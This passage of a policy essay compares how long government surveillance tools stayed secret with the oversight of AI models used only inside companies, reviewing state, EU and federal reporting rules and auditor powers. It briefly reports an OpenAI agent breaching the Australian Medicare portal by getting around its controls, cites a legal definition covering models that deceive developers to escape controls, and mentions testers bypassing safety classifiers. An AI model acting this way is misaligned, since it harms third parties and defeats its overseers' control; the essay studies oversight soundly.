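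### What the House inquiry changed

The committee also found that the legal standard depended on who was using the device and where. According to EFF, the Justice Department told federal agents in a 1997 bulletin that neither the Constitution nor any statute limited their warrantless use of a simulator, and the department followed that guidance until 2015. Most states had no law requiring a warrant. Many local forces used the pen register standard, under which police need only say that the information is relevant to an investigation.

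Before the committee had finished, the Justice Department, DHS and the Internal Revenue Service adopted policies that required a warrant, and the inspector general who oversees the tax service, who also had a simulator, agreed to stop upgrading it, which in effect retired it. The committee credits its investigation with these changes, and EFF points out that the Justice Department and DHS acted just before the formal hearings. The committee probably deserves part of the credit, but senators and journalists had been pressing the departments since 2014.

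The inquiry counted the devices but not how many times agents had used them. EFF wanted Congress to make agencies report each year how often, when, where and against whom they used simulators. It also warned that members of the public can't enforce an internal policy and a new administration can drop it.

DHS OIG's *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* (2023), a later audit by the department's inspector general, found that agents did not always follow the rules. In the cases the auditors reviewed, agents had obtained the search warrants they needed, HSToday reports, so they seem to have followed the most important of the new rules. But they did not always get the separate court order that the pen register law requires, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023). The audit is labelled "Law Enforcement Sensitive", as the FBI's simulator papers were.

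That September the same office found that three DHS agencies had bought phone-location data from commercial sellers without completing the privacy assessment that a 2002 law requires before such purchases (DHS OIG, 2023). Anyone relying on the published assessments to learn what the agencies were using would have missed the purchases.

### New York's surveillance register

New York City has one of the most detailed standing reporting requirements. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the city's police department, the NYPD, to publish a draft policy for each new surveillance tool at least 90 days before using it. The public has 45 days to comment, and the department then has 45 days to publish the final version. If the department is enhancing an existing tool or using it in a new way, it can attach an addendum to the old policy instead. The city's Department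 of Investigation audits the policies every year.

The NYPD has relied heavily on addenda to existing policies. On 11 April 2023 it announced a robot dog called Digidog, a patrol robot called K5 and StarChase, which attaches GPS trackers to moving cars. The same year it introduced a fingerprint-scanning app and an app that shows officers police data about a place when they point a phone at it. The NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) found that the department had published no new policy for any of the five. The department issued addenda covering four of them on the day of the announcement. It said Digidog didn't need one because its policy on "situational awareness cameras" already covered the robot.

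The auditors accepted that the other four were enhancements, but not Digidog, which they thought had needed its own policy since 2021. The policies also still left out required information, such as how long police keep the data. The auditors had warned about such grouping in their first audit, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022). City & State (2024) reports that the NYPD maintained it was complying.

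A policy can also satisfy the law without telling readers much. The first audit found that the facial recognition policy "largely complies" with the Act but gives minimal information about how police use the technology, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. A later audit found that the drone policy did not fully disclose the drones' capabilities, and amNewYork mentions a glass-smashing attachment.

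In February 2025 Jocelyn Strauber, the head of the Department of Investigation, told the city council that her staff could not feasibly audit every NYPD surveillance tool each year, according to citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits* (2025). They therefore chose a few tools of particular public concern.

The council amended the law that year. One of the new laws, on intro.nyc, requires the NYPD to give investigators a list every six months of the tools it has acquired or stopped using. Investigators can compare that list with the published policies, which should make grouping easier to spot if the list is complete.

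Another of the 2025 laws, also on intro.nyc, requires the NYPD to name every outside body with access to its surveillance data. It doesn't clearly cover police getting results from another body's tool. The NYPD's policy lets it compare faces only with arrest and parole photos. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* describes how police identified a student protester through a fire marshal, who searched for his face with Clearview AI and found pictures from his high school formal, among other results. The Legal Aid Society (2025) has alleged that police routinely had other city agencies run searches that the police could not run themselves.

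The latest audit, published on 17 November 2026, found that the NYPD largely complies with the Act but has gaps in its training, oversight and record keeping for facial recognition, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The audit includes a letter about Trevis Williams, whom police arrested after a facial recognition search. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says police were looking for a man who was 5 feet 6 inches.

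### New Orleans and the private cameras

Police in New Orleans avoided the city's reporting rule by getting help from a private organisation. According to The Register's *Show us your face* (2025), the council relaxed a ban on facial recognition in 2022 so that police could use it to investigate violent crimes, provided a person checked each match. Police also had to give the council details of their searches.

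From early 2023, New Orleans police officers received alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras in the city. Bolts reports that the non-profit bought and placed the cameras and kept the list of wanted people, and that its arrangement with the police was informal. Police used the alerts in dozens of arrests, according to The Marshall Project (2025). The public learned of the alerts in May 2025, a little over two years after they began, from The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), which found that the department had left these cases out of its reports to the city council.

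Accounts differ on how secret the arrangement was. Project NOLA's founder, Bryan Lagarde, says he was open about the technology from the start, according to Michigan Public (2025). The ACLU of Louisiana says the ordinance did not allow an outside body to use live facial recognition. Both may be right, since Lagarde could have been open about the cameras while police left their use of them out of the reports.

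Police had paused the alerts in April 2025, after the Post began asking questions, Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reports. A council member then proposed an ordinance to authorise the use of outside providers, with new reporting requirements, but it did not advance, according to WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*

### The federal list of AI uses

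Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in their early inventories, but that 15 of the agencies had given incomplete or inaccurate data. The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department do not have to publish inventories.

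An inventory can still fill in details about a tool that is already public. In June 2025, leaked emails revealed Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to scan faces. DHS listed the app in its inventory in January 2026 and named NEC as the supplier. The inventory also dated the app's first operational use to May 2025, a detail that leaks often leave out.

These registers all depend on the user of a tool to report it, describe it accurately and decide whether it is new. The POST Act sets no fine for a missing policy, and its auditors can only make recommendations. Even so, the New York auditors found gaps because the law specified what the policies should contain. In New Orleans, police had apparently left out a whole system, and it took reporters to find it.

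### What AI companies must report

A congressional committee could ask AI companies how many models their staff use that nobody outside the company can, when they started using them, and for what. The House asked the agencies similar questions. The committee could subpoena the answers and, unlike the FTC, would be largely free to publish them. But it would get only one set of answers, and the models described might be out of date by the time the answers were published.

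Several new laws create continuing duties instead. The state laws put their main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

| Rule | Trigger | Content and recipient | Deadline | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use; a critical safety incident | Confidential risk summary and incident report, to the state Office of Emergency Services | Summary every three months or on another agreed schedule; incident within 15 days | None required |
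| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, plus developing or operating a frontier model in the state | The same kinds of report, plus registration of the company, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Summary every quarter; incident within 72 hours; registration before starting, then every two years | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Duties similar to the other two states', plus an audit | Audit every year from 2028 | Independent auditor |
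| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Putting a model on the EU market, and arguably using one internally in the EU; a serious incident | Safety framework, model report and incident reports, to the EU's AI Office | Model report by release; incident within 2 to 15 days | AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Planning to release a model with strong hacking abilities, if the company volunteers | Access to the model, for federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Government testing |

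California also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. It must cover internal use and the security of unreleased models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Companies can redact trade secrets but must keep the full version for five years, PolicyRisk notes. Unlike the POST Act, SB 53 has fines of up to $1 million per violation, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

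The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York had opened registration for large AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

In Europe, the Code of Practice explains how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Act binds them all, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break its rules on general-purpose models.

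The incident rules are narrow. California counts an incident as critical if it involves death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI had recorded its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August 2026 and told the Australian government 29 days later. It probably had no duty to report the breach under California's or New York's definition, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around a government website's controls rather than OpenAI's own. If the breach had counted as critical, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's deadline on 27 August.

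### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that could leave internal use outside these rules. Some of the law has changed since then.

One problem is unclear scope. The California and New York laws require a company to describe how it reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The threshold could depend on how many staff use the model, for how long, or how much the company relies on the results. The executive order leaves out more because it covers only models that a company plans to release. The America First Policy Institute notes that the order also has companies and the government work out which "model(s) under development" are covered, but leaves unclear whether officials can test them.

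European law is harder to interpret. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper think covers internal deployment in the EU. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply instead when a model is placed on the market. But a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system that it puts into service. On that reading, the rules would cover most models that a company in the EU uses internally for real work. Kwon and Casper also say that the AI Office would mainly see a company's general safety framework for such models, because the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. These two readings seem to conflict, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due too.

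The rules also leave a gap because assessments happen at fixed points, while internal models can change every day. A company can train its model on its own code, connect it to other models or make several variants of it, without a release date to prompt a new assessment. California and New York let each company decide which changes are big enough to disclose. The European code calls for an update when a change materially undermines the company's earlier safety case, but the company also makes that judgment. A company that makes many small changes may never have to call any of them material. The NYPD had similar freedom to decide what counted as an enhancement.

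The last gap is that regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper give the example of a 2025 federal bill that would have let the Energy Department request a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If a company refused, the department could only have penalised it by blocking the model's release, which wouldn't deter a company that never planned to release the model.

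The newer rules have narrowed this gap a little. New York learns from registration which companies to ask, but not which models they have. Illinois will have auditors, who may come across a model that a company left out, depending on how much they can see.

### A model that never leaves the building

Suppose a company finishes training a model in mid-March 2027. Its engineers use it to write training code from 1 April until 30 September, then replace it without releasing it. The company is a large frontier developer with offices in California, New York and Illinois, but none in Europe. It sends the states its summaries on the last day of each quarter.

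- **Before training:** New York has the company's registration, which does not mention the model.
- **1 April:** Nobody outside has to be told that the engineers have started using it. The company has to follow its published framework, which may require an internal risk review first.
- **30 June:** The company sends California and New York their first summaries since the work began. If it has assessed the model's risks, the summaries should cover that assessment, though the laws do not clearly require them to name the model or describe its work.
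- **30 September:** The second summaries are due as the engineers stop using the model.
- **2028:** The company has its first Illinois audit, at least three months after it retired the model.

The states might therefore learn something about the model after three months. The company would not have to tell the public anything. California requires transparency reports only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, and Plural Policy confirms that the internal-use summaries are exempt from records requests. The executive order would not apply because the company never planned a release.

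A critical incident would have to be reported sooner, within 72 hours of discovery in New York and 15 days in California. European law might also apply if the company has engineers in Dublin. The AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a computing threshold that is a tenth of California's. Whether this covers a model used only by the company's own staff depends on the meaning of "placing on the market", which is disputed.

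In 2026, the same model would have triggered only the California summaries. The law has improved, but it still mostly produces confidential descriptions of risk. A state official could read both summaries carefully and still not know that one unreleased model had been writing training code for six months.

### Asking for more detail

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for companies to answer, under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They would start with four that they think cost companies little:

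1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

An honest answer to the second question would probably reveal the model in the example, at least in outline. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. That could move the first report to around 1 April.

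They also considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had been running, but gave these questions lower priority. That is reasonable for judging danger, since a model's tasks and supervision are more useful to know than its age, but it seems the wrong choice for finding undisclosed models. A count and start dates would be easy to compare from quarter to quarter, and auditors could check them against the company's own records. General descriptions, like the NYPD's camera policy, can stay the same while what they describe changes.

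A company could still call a new model an update to an old one. To avoid arguments over what counts as new, the America First Policy Institute would base disclosure on the classified tests of hacking ability that the government is developing under the executive order. A company would have to disclose any model that matches or beats its previous best score, whatever the model's stage of development. The institute suggests that the government could get immediate access to such models, or at least regular reports, perhaps monthly, with test scores and the amount of computing power used internally. Because the tests measure only hacking, a model that was excellent at AI research but scored below the company's previous best on hacking could go unnoticed until the government added other tests.

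Kwon and Casper describe two other possible triggers. A rule could apply when a model does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive systems. This is close to what matters, but it depends on the company's own description. A rule could also apply after a model has used a certain amount of computing power in operation. That is harder to misrepresent, but a harmless task may use far more computing power than a dangerous one.

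### Audits and resident evaluators

Better questions don't help much if nobody checks the answers. Charnock and colleagues think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their public frameworks create a written record that others can use against them later. But others can use that record only if the truth comes out some other way, and leaving out a model that nobody else knows about is much safer for a company than making a false claim about a public one.

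Outside testers have already found faults in systems that companies chose to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen their models' inputs and outputs, and the testers found several ways around them. An auditor looking for models a company has left off its list would need different powers, such as the right to choose which staff to interview and to compare the list with the company's computing records.

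Some proposals would put evaluators inside the companies permanently. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for legislation that includes resident evaluators, mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the model in the example counted as much stronger, its engineers could not have used it for that purpose before mid-May. The wait would also create a fixed point at which someone outside the company had to know that the model existed, provided the law required the company to report the end of training.

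The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators in the companies too. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the summer of 2028.

Kwon and Casper compare AI companies with nuclear plants, where the American regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. An inspector who is there every day can ask why a model that isn't on the list keeps coming up in meetings. But AI models are harder to count than reactors and can be copied to another building overnight. Resident evaluators may also become too friendly with the staff they depend on for explanations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects for a different reason and has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture",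 Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can afford rules that would burden a small competitor, although a revenue threshold like the states' would reduce that problem.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything, but Charnock and colleagues would treat training methods differently from safeguards. Explaining how a company trains a model to behave well rarely helps an attacker, while explaining which messages trigger an alarm might. Regulators would also need good security, because a file describing every company's strongest unreleased models would be a valuable target for theft.

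Requiring companies to publish whatever their safety teams find could also make managers less willing to look for problems. Charnock and colleagues cite METR for this concern and suggest that some reviews stay confidential. Confidential reviews would probably be franker, but if every review is confidential, the public has to trust the regulator as well as the company.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the cost of reporting. Charnock and colleagues don't offer one, but they expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to make an inventory of its internal models. A company that can't easily do this has a safety problem whether or not it has to report. Later reports could reuse test results and the summaries that companies already send to the states.

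### What auditors must be free to say

Outside auditors will almost always have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, because publishing a model's weights or an unrepaired security flaw would be dangerous. But the FBI's agreement with local police was also meant at first to protect sensitive equipment, and it ended up controlling what officers could tell judges. The House committee's remedy, a duty of candour to the courts, would suit AI audits too.

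An auditor should not need the company's permission to tell a regulator about a suspected breach of the law or a false or incomplete report. That has to include a model missing from the reports, even if the auditor found it while checking something else. The auditor's contract needs to include this right, because California's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors.

American financial law has precedents for this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to it. If a company's auditor finds a serious illegal act and senior managers fail to deal with it, the auditor must report it to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must.

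Courts need the same access. A contract could reasonably require an auditor to notify the company of a subpoena, so that the company can ask the judge to seal technical details, but it should not require the auditor to get the company's approval before answering. The FBI's agreement required both notice and approval.

Auditors also need to be able to tell the public that the agreement exists, who paid for the audit, what they asked to see and what the company refused to show them, none of which reveals any technology. Otherwise a company could show an auditor three of its four models and publish the favourable result, and the auditor could not correct the impression that there were only three.

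## How long the secrets lasted, and which cases are missing

An auditor who is free to speak is most useful while the model is still running. Most of the ways secret surveillance was exposed would be much too slow for that.

| Case | First known use | First solid public evidence | Lag | First route | What stayed hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal cell-site simulators | 1995 or earlier | Late 2011 | About 16 years | Court case | How often agents used them |
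| Baltimore's simulators | 2007 | April 2015 | About 8 years | Court case | How many uses had no court order |
| Hemisphere | 2007 | September 2013 | About 6.5 years | Records request | Officials' legal doubts; some of the agencies using it |
| Bulk phone records | 2006 | June 2013 | About 7 years | Leak | How much of the country's call data the NSA was getting |
| Pegasus, through WhatsApp | April 2018 | May 2019 | About 1 year | Technical measurement | The governments behind the attacks |
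| Clearview AI | February 2019 | January 2020 | 11 months | Records request | How widely police used it, beyond the company's own figures |

### Choosing the dates

The longest lag is also the least certain. EPIC dates the FBI's use of simulators to 1995 or earlier. In September 2011 the Wall Street Journal profiled the StingRay, and Bohm (2011), in *You're Getting Warmer*, explained the device to the ACLU's readers a few days later. That autumn the government admitted using one to find Daniel Rigmaiden. It had still been preparing to argue that neither the public nor defendants should learn about the tool, according to Granick (2011), in *Stingray Bites Man. Will the Fourth Amendment Bite Back?*

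Specialists could have read about such devices much earlier. Pell and Soghoian cite a 1991 report that Harris was marketing a device called the TriggerFish to police, the 1995 court order about a "digital analyzer", and a 1997 Justice Department bulletin. They describe this older device as passive, meaning that it picked up signals between phones and real masts without imitating a mast. If a simulator must imitate a mast, these early mentions would not count, but EPIC's 1995 start date might not either.

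The best alternative end date is 2008. The ACLU requested Justice Department records on phone tracking in November 2007, sued with EFF in July 2008, and got the first documents that September. The documents showed that the FBI had a simulator. Myers, writing for the ACLU, warned of "the risk" that agents would use it without asking a court. The 2011 evidence showed what agents had done to a particular person, not just what they might do. With 2008 as the end date, the lag would still be about 13 years.

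Baltimore's dates come from Detective Cabreja's testimony. Another detective had cited the FBI agreement in court five months earlier, without revealing how long or how often police had used the device. The first two rows involve the same technology, so they are not independent evidence of how long secrets last. By 2014 the public defender Janine Meckler could read about the Stingray online. Without the federal exposure, Baltimore's secret might have lasted longer.

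The lag in the phone records row starts with the 2006 court orders. Counting from late 2001, when the NSA began collecting such records under presidential orders, would make it nearly 12 years. USA Today described the collection in May 2006, but the phone companies' denials left the matter unsettled until the Snowden leak. Hemisphere is easier to date because it has no known mention before its exposure.

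The Pegasus row covers only the attacks through WhatsApp, for which court evidence gives a start date. Citizen Lab had already exposed the spyware itself in August 2016, about five years after Mexico began using it in 2011, according to later press reports. The Clearview row uses the Indiana police trial as its start date.

### From existence to scale

People often learned that a tool existed from a document they had not known to ask for. Rigmaiden found one word in a postal inspector's file, and Drew Hendricks received slides that an agency had probably sent by mistake. Figures on the scale of surveillance came mostly from those who held the records: a detective under cross-examination in Baltimore, WhatsApp, and the departments that answered the House committee. The committee's count of federal cell-site simulators came five years after the Journal's story.

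One exposure often prompted the questions that led to the next. EPIC requested the FBI's simulator records in February 2012 because of Rigmaiden's case, then sued and got thirteen batches of documents by the end of July 2013. One batch (FBI, 2013) included emails in which FBI officials discussed the Journal's question about the stingray's "legal status" in September 2011, less than a week before the story ran. The lawsuit also produced the censored secrecy agreement that MuckRock later matched with Tacoma's copy.

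Timing can also link cases that have separate sources. The Hemisphere story appeared three months after Snowden's first leak, when phone records were already in the news, although EFF calls the program's discovery "pure serendipity". Because the cases are linked in these ways, six lags are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

### Deep and shallow secrets

How long a secret lasts depends partly on whether outsiders know there is something to look for. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) calls a government secret deep when a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that nobody else can check or influence what they do. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens know the government is withholding something and can partly guess what. For example, photographs of prisoner abuse are a shallow secret if an agency admits it has them but refuses to release them, and a deep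 one if nobody outside knows they exist. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele first drew the distinction for private dealings such as contracts, so it can also apply to companies.

Most secrets fall somewhere in between. Pozen judges a secret's depth by how many people know it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A few Justice Department lawyers who learned of a CIA assassination plot might do more to stop it than a larger number of intelligence officers, because enforcing the law is the lawyers' job.

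On this scale, the phone records programme was a shallower secret than the cell-site simulator even before Snowden. A secret court had approved it, and senators who knew about it had hinted at it publicly. Pell and Soghoian point out that in more than two decades the simulator did not get even this muted scrutiny from Congress. Phone companies also know when they hand over records, while only a simulator's operator knows that it has intercepted anything.

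Judges did not always know either. In 2012 Judge Owsley, a federal magistrate in Texas, refused an application to use a StingRay. The next year he said he might have seen such an application before "and not realized what it was". In his 1995 order, Judge Edwards ruled that the agents did not need a court order for their device. Pell and Soghoian think this probably reinforced the Justice Department's view that it did not have to ask. The ruling may therefore have helped keep the devices secret, because agents who didn't ask left no application for anyone to find.

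Pozen warns that lawsuits and records requests work badly against deep secrets because somebody has to know enough to ask. The table partly supports him. Records requests uncovered Hemisphere and Clearview even though the requesters had not known to ask for them. But Hendricks, who found Hemisphere, was lucky, and the people who found Clearview were already asking about facial recognition. Pozen also considers leaks "too unreliable, partial, and belated" to make up for the weakness of lawsuits and requests. The Washington Post revealed the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005, perhaps four years after they opened, and the government's 2002 legal memo on torture took nearly two years to leak.

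Condon, a law professor, argues that people have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct.

The existence of unreleased AI models is now a very shallow secret, since more than two dozen people discussed them with Mills. What a particular model is doing this month can still be a deep secret. Pozen calls this the problem of specification, meaning that hardly any secret is deep if described broadly enough. During the Second World War, everyone expected the government to be developing weapons, but few people had reason to expect an atomic bomb. A regulator who knows that companies have unreleased models can ask for a list of them, but might not think to ask whether one of them wrote the safety tests for its successor.

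### Why the average misleads

The six lags average about 6.6 years. That is not a good estimate of how long such secrets usually last, because the table includes only secrets that were exposed.

Suppose that many programmes all began ten years ago, and that each has the same chance of coming out in any year, however long it has already lasted. As in the leak model, the time a secret lasts then follows an exponential distribution. If the mean is μ = 20 years, the share that has come out within T = 10 years is:

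1 − e^(−T/μ) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

The mean lag among those programmes is:

μ − T × e^(−T/μ) / (1 − e^(−T/μ)) = 20 − 10 × 0.607 / 0.393 ≈ 4.6 years

Averaging only the known cases would give less than a quarter of the true average, and the result would barely change if secrets lasted longer. If they lasted 50 years on average, the mean lag among known cases would be 4.8 years, and in this model it stays below five years however long secrets last. The share of programmes exposed would fall from 39% to 18%, but nobody can calculate that share without knowing how many programmes are still secret.

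We can use that number to calculate the true mean. Of 100 programmes, about 39 would have been exposed after an average of 4.6 years, and the other 61 would still be secret after ten years. That adds up to about 790 years of secrecy, and dividing by the 39 exposures gives a mean of about 20 years.

Real programmes start at different times, and their chance of exposure changes, as it did in Baltimore. The table also leaves out secrets that came out within weeks, which makes the average too high. Researchers could find many of these in old newspapers, but they can't look up secrets that are still being kept.

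One partial solution is to start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the leaked catalogue of ICE's tools, which has 115 systems. A researcher could try to find out when ICE began using each one and whether that use had been mentioned publicly before the leak. The systems with no earlier mention would be the kind of case missing from the table. This would cover only one agency, and only tools that it was willing to list for its own investigators.

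### Evidence that arrives too late

AI models stay internal for much less time. The America First Policy Institute estimates that internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Even Clearview, the shortest case in the table, stayed secret for more than six months. If evidence about a model like GPT-4 took as long to emerge as evidence about Hemisphere did, a company could use and replace a dozen such models in the meantime.

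Late evidence can still show who approved a deployment, whether the company told regulators the truth, and who should pay for any harm. But it cannot help anyone decide whether to restrict a model while the company is using it. Similarly, Pozen would call the assassination plot a deep secret even if the public learned of it immediately after the killing, because by then it was too late to influence the decision. With AI, the effects of a bad decision could also outlast the model because, as Kwon and Casper argue, internal use shapes what a company releases later.

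Slow routes are more useful for exposing a practice than a particular model. Baltimore's police switched to the Hailstorm but kept using the same court form, so evidence about the older device still mattered. If a company routinely let its models approve changes to training code, evidence about a retired model could likewise help people question what its successors were doing.

The usual figures for AI delays also have missing cases, because only released models have a release date. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally and never release it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant thought companies would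 keep their strongest model and use it to train the cheaper ones they sell. In that case, a six-month delay before a cheaper model's release would be little evidence of how long the company used its strongest one.

Pozen prefers a rule that requires officials to disclose the types of activity they undertake and their legal authority, but lets them withhold the details. Swedish government bodies, for example, keep an official register of their documents. Disclosure under such a rule doesn't depend on an outsider becoming suspicious, so the law can set a deadline for it. Officials may still ignore the rule, but they would be breaking the law, which gives Congress, the courts and the public a stronger case for punishing them if the secret comes out.

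### Do AI companies leak faster?

How long surveillance tools stayed secret may be a poor guide to AI companies, which seem much worse at keeping secrets. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was testing Mythos, its most capable model so far, after finding descriptions of it in a public data store. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, according to Nolan (2026). Days later, it accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code as well.

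Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it, according to Dave Kasten, quoted in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. This suggests a lag of weeks or a few months, though it does not date the leak exactly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the model in April and released the first public model of that class in June. The leak therefore came early enough for outsiders to comment on the release. The researchers in the interview study also mentioned insider leaks, a culture of boasting and commercial pressure to sell as reasons capabilities might not stay internal.

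This is good evidence that the existence of a major model can leak quickly, but weaker evidence about internal use. Fortune's source was a draft blog post about an upcoming model, and a company that never plans to release a model has no reason to write such a post. Some AI disclosures are also slower. The Australian public learned of OpenAI's Medicare breach after 98 days, longer than the two-month lead the institute estimates.

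The missing cases may also make AI companies seem worse at keeping secrets than they are. These companies have used very capable models for real work for only a few years, so every known lag must be short. If the programmes in the worked example had begun three years ago instead of ten, the mean lag among known cases would be about 1.5 years, even though the true mean would still be 20.

A fair test would compare the shares of AI secrets and surveillance secrets that came out within the same period after first use, such as six months. For each AI model, it would need the dates when staff began using it for real work, when outsiders first had evidence that it existed, when they first had evidence of its internal use, and when the company announced and released it, if it ever did. It should also record whether outsiders could use the model, since Charnock and colleagues expect the capabilities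 of unreleased models to be especially hard to assess. The test would have to include models that are still secret, counting each as hidden for at least as long as it has been in use.

Only the companies, or auditors who can see their records, could reveal those missing cases. A company could publish a list of its retired internal models after two years, with the dates of use, without revealing much that still mattered to competitors. If the press had reported most of the listed models within two months of first use, leaks from AI companies would be fast enough to matter. If outsiders had never heard of most of them, the Mythos leak would look like an exception.
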